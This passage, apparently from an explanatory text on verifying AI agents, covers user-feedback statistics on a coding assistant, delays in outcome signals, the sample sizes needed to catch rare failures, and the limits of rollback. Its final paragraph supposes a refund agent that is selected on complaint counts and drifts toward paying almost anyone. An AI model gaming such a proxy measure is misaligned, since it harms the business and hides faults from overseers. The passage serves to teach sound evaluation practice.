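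Users' reports cover even more of what people do with a program, and *The Verification Horizon* calls users the most faithful verifiers because they know what they wanted. The Qwen Team used a language model to label the replies that experienced engineers at the company gave to a coding assistant over about 536,000 rounds of conversation. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of the replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. The negative replies were usually clear, but most of the time the engineers moved on to the next request, which may mean that the work was right or that they hadn't yet noticed it was wrong.

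Reports are also a poor way to find faults that benefit the user. A customer who gets £20 instead of £40 will probably complain, but one who gets £80 may say nothing. In this example, the check furthest from real use is most likely to catch the fault in time, provided the tester thinks of a late reply and looks at the payment service's records.

### Why companies can't rely on outcomes alone

Outcomes often arrive too late to guide the agent. A coding agent may revise its program several times an hour, while a shop may compare its accounts with the payment service's only once a month. By then, the agent may have built many other features on top of a faulty one.

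Rare failures take a long time to appear. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one late reply, the shop would need to send about 3,000 refunds through the new version. If it makes 2,000 refunds a day and sends 5% of them through that version, this takes 30 days. A one-day trial would have less than a 10% chance of including a late reply.

Rollback also restores only the program. It doesn't recover money customers have spent, delete an email they have read or make leaked personal data private again. To prevent this harm, the shop needs a safeguard such as the unique reference or a rule that blocks any second payment for the same order until a person approves it. Checks in an imitation environment are especially valuable for these risks, because a failure there harms nobody.

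An outcome measure can also become a target. If the shop kept whichever version of the refund agent produced the fewest complaints, it would probably end up with one that pays almost everyone who asks, including people who aren't owed anything. Live use does avoid the kind of leak that makes a held-out suite less reliable over time, since each new version handles new customers. But a measure that leaves something out will still miss it with new customers, so a shop that counts only complaints could pay refunds twice for years without its figures getting worse.
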